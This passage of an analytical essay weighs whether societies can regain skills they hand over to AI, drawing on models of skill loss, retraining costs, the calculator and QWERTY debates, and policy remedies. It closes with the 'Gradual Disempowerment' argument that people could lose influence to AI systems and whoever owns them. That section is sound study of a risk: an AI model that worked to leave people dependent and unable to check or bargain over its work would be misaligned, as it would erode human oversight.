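Whether competition leads firms to neglect training depends partly on workers. A young programmer who refuses jobs that teach her nothing gives employers a reason to let her write code herself, though she has less choice when firms are hiring few beginners. A rule that applies to every firm removes the disadvantage of training workers when competitors don't, provided it covers the skill that is fading. Rules on simulator sessions do this for airlines.

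Equipment and staffing can make it hard for a group to stop using automation even if everyone keeps their skills. Suppose a hospital needs 16 radiologists to read its scans without AI and 10 with it. After some years it employs 10 and has given up the extra rooms and training posts. If it then decides to stop using AI, all 10 may read scans as well as ever, but it is six radiologists short, and new ones take years to train. Other hospitals that want to stop at the same time will compete for the same few radiologists. Studies of forgetting don't measure this kind of dependence, which could become hard to reverse within a few years of adopting AI.

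AI may also do the work better than anyone could after retraining. Margondai and colleagues report that AI systems have surpassed expert scores on many well-defined tasks, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, often within a year or two of being far behind. In Lambiotte's model, even a population of experts adopts AI once AI-assisted work is worth more than their unaided work, so restoring their skill wouldn't change their decision. A hospital in this position would make more mistakes if it went back to unaided diagnosis, and doctors and patients would reasonably refuse that.

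Dependence of that kind is common and often harmless. Most people couldn't live as they do without electricity or antibiotics, and few regard this as a trap. Dependence becomes a problem if the AI fails, or if whoever controls it raises the price or uses it against the people who depend on it. Keeping some human skill is a form of insurance against this, since a surgeon who is worse than the machine is still much better than no surgeon.

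### People who keep the skill

Hardly any skill disappears from a whole society at once. Hobbyists still forge knives by hand and sail without satellite navigation. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for about two decades, yet people still spend thousands of hours learning the game, often with a program as their coach. Specialists also remain wherever a few customers or a regulator insist on human work. In the replacement model, even one trained worker in 40 can start a quick recovery, which suggests that these remaining skilled people matter a great deal.

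Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, makes a similar objection to Acemoglu and colleagues. Their model has identical groups of people, each of which decides once how much effort to put into learning and is then replaced by the next. Robbins argues that overlapping generations would change the results on whether knowledge collapses. The title refers to an idea from evolutionary anthropology, that women past childbearing age helped younger relatives to survive. Older experts, whose habits formed before AI, can similarly help younger people by passing on knowledge.

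The objection holds for the first few decades. After that, it depends on whether the older experts teach anyone, because without pupils they will all have left the workforce within 40 years. Hobbies are an unreliable safeguard because people choose them for pleasure, so some people will always play chess but few will check tax allocations in their spare time. Recordings of experts at work would preserve more tacit knowledge than written records, if they were made before the experts retired.

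### AI as the teacher

A society that loses its human teachers could learn from AI instead. That would remove the sudden difficulty at the end of the replacement model, since retired experts would no longer be the only source of the skill, but most of the practice hours would remain. If, for example, AI tutors cut the time by a quarter for everyone, restoring the skill after 40 years would take 1,500 hours instead of 2,000.

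Whether AI can teach people a skill they have lost depends on why they want it back. If they enjoy working unaided, or regulators require a human check, the AI can still teach them. But if they want the skill back because the AI has stopped working or they no longer trust it, they have lost their teacher too. Human skill is valuable as insurance mainly in these cases. A society could partly solve this problem by keeping older AI systems on its own computers for teaching, much as the accounting firm relied on an offline copy of its old program.

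### Skills that nobody misses

People have given up many skills without regret. Few adults can extract a square root by hand, and hardly anyone wants that ability back. Kallel and El Louadi note that critics made similar predictions of mental decline about writing, printing and the telephone, and Plato's Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful. Kallel and El Louadi argue that these false alarms should make people more sceptical of new warnings.

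Calculators are the best-studied example. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills. However, the pupils were still having mathematics lessons, and their teachers had added calculators to practice, so these findings would be a poor guide to what happens if software does the whole exercise.

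The comparison with calculators has other limits. A calculator takes over one step, and the person still has to decide what to calculate. Kallel and El Louadi accept that AI agents may be the first widely used tools to replace the reasoning itself. Calculators are also cheap, simple and made by many companies, and anyone can check one against another. Nobody can withdraw them or quietly change how they work. People can safely forget long division because they are unlikely to lose access to calculators. An AI service that a few companies run from large data centres is riskier to depend on.

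It therefore makes sense to ask which skills are worth the effort of keeping. People can reasonably let a skill lapse if the tool that replaces it rarely fails, its results are easy to check and the tool itself is easy to replace. Emergency surgery and running a power grid fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Writing routine emails probably meets all three, so people could let that skill lapse unless writing also teaches them to think clearly.

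### The typewriter keyboard

Economists have argued for decades about whether societies get stuck with inferior technologies. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David claimed that this had happened with QWERTY, the standard keyboard layout. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, while offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s which suggested that retraining typists on a rival layout, Dvorak, would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. Economists call such an outcome path-dependent because it depends on early events that no longer matter in themselves.

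In 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the evidence for Dvorak was poor. They questioned the Navy study's methods and pointed to a 1956 study for the US government. In that study, typists who switched to Dvorak needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further training, they improved less than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that inefficient lock-in should be rare, because if switching to a better standard is worth more than it costs, somebody can make money by organising the switch.

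Applied to AI, their argument suggests that people who don't relearn a skill have usually made a reasonable choice. Hospitals would pay for retraining in unaided diagnosis if they thought the skill was worth the cost. On this view, lasting dependence is mostly evidence that AI is useful.

The argument is weaker for skills than for keyboards because the people who invest in a skill often don't receive the benefit. A doctor who thinks through a case, for example, shares what she learns with colleagues who pay nothing for it. In Battu's model, too, individuals count the gains from AI now and undervalue what their ability would be worth to others after an unexpected change, so they use more AI than is best for society. The time needed to retrain also grows with delay, from 800 hours a worker to 2,000 in the replacement model. A firm that waits 20 years to change keyboards pays roughly what it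 would have paid at the start, but one that delays retraining pays more and may no longer find a teacher.

Even so, somebody has to show that restoring a skill would be worth the cost. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the Acemoglu model, describes an expensive remedy: a temporary moratorium on AI agents until general knowledge has recovered, followed by a permanent limit on their accuracy. The moratorium works in the model because removing the AI lowers the amount of knowledge needed for recovery. Kallel and El Louadi think such a limit is politically unrealistic, since no company wants to make its product worse and no country wants to do so alone. They prefer improving how people share what they learn, which also protects knowledge in the model. This would cost much less and would be useful even if the trap doesn't exist.

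### If every lost skill came back overnight

One way to tell which of these claims depend on skill is to imagine every lost skill restored overnight. In the replacement model, this would solve the problem for a generation, though it would return if newcomers still didn't train. In the models with tipping points, the recovery would last only if AI were below a certain accuracy or people used it less than before. Otherwise the same incentives would erode the skills again.

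In Lambiotte's model, a return to unaided work depends partly on who has the skill. In one set of simulations, skill held by people who already worked without AI contributed about three times as much to a return as skill held by people still using it, whose ability kept fading until they switched. Retraining courses would therefore achieve little if everyone went straight back to AI afterwards. A smaller group that kept working unaided, and earned enough to continue, might achieve more.

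Enfeeblement is partly a claim about skill. So far, research on relearning gives more reason than the word suggests to hope that people could take back work they had handed over, at least while some trained people remain. It offers much less evidence about why they would want to. If convenience and competition led people to hand over the work, those pressures would still exist when they tried to take it back.

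The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* would hardly change if people could regain all their skills. They would still have little influence if AI did the same work better and more cheaply. The argument depends on who owns AI systems, what governments need from their citizens and whether voters can make institutions serve them when their labour no longer matters, so evidence on forgetting can't confirm or refute it. Skill would still help indirectly, because people who can check an AI system's work, or do without it for a few weeks, are in a better position to bargain with whoever runs it.
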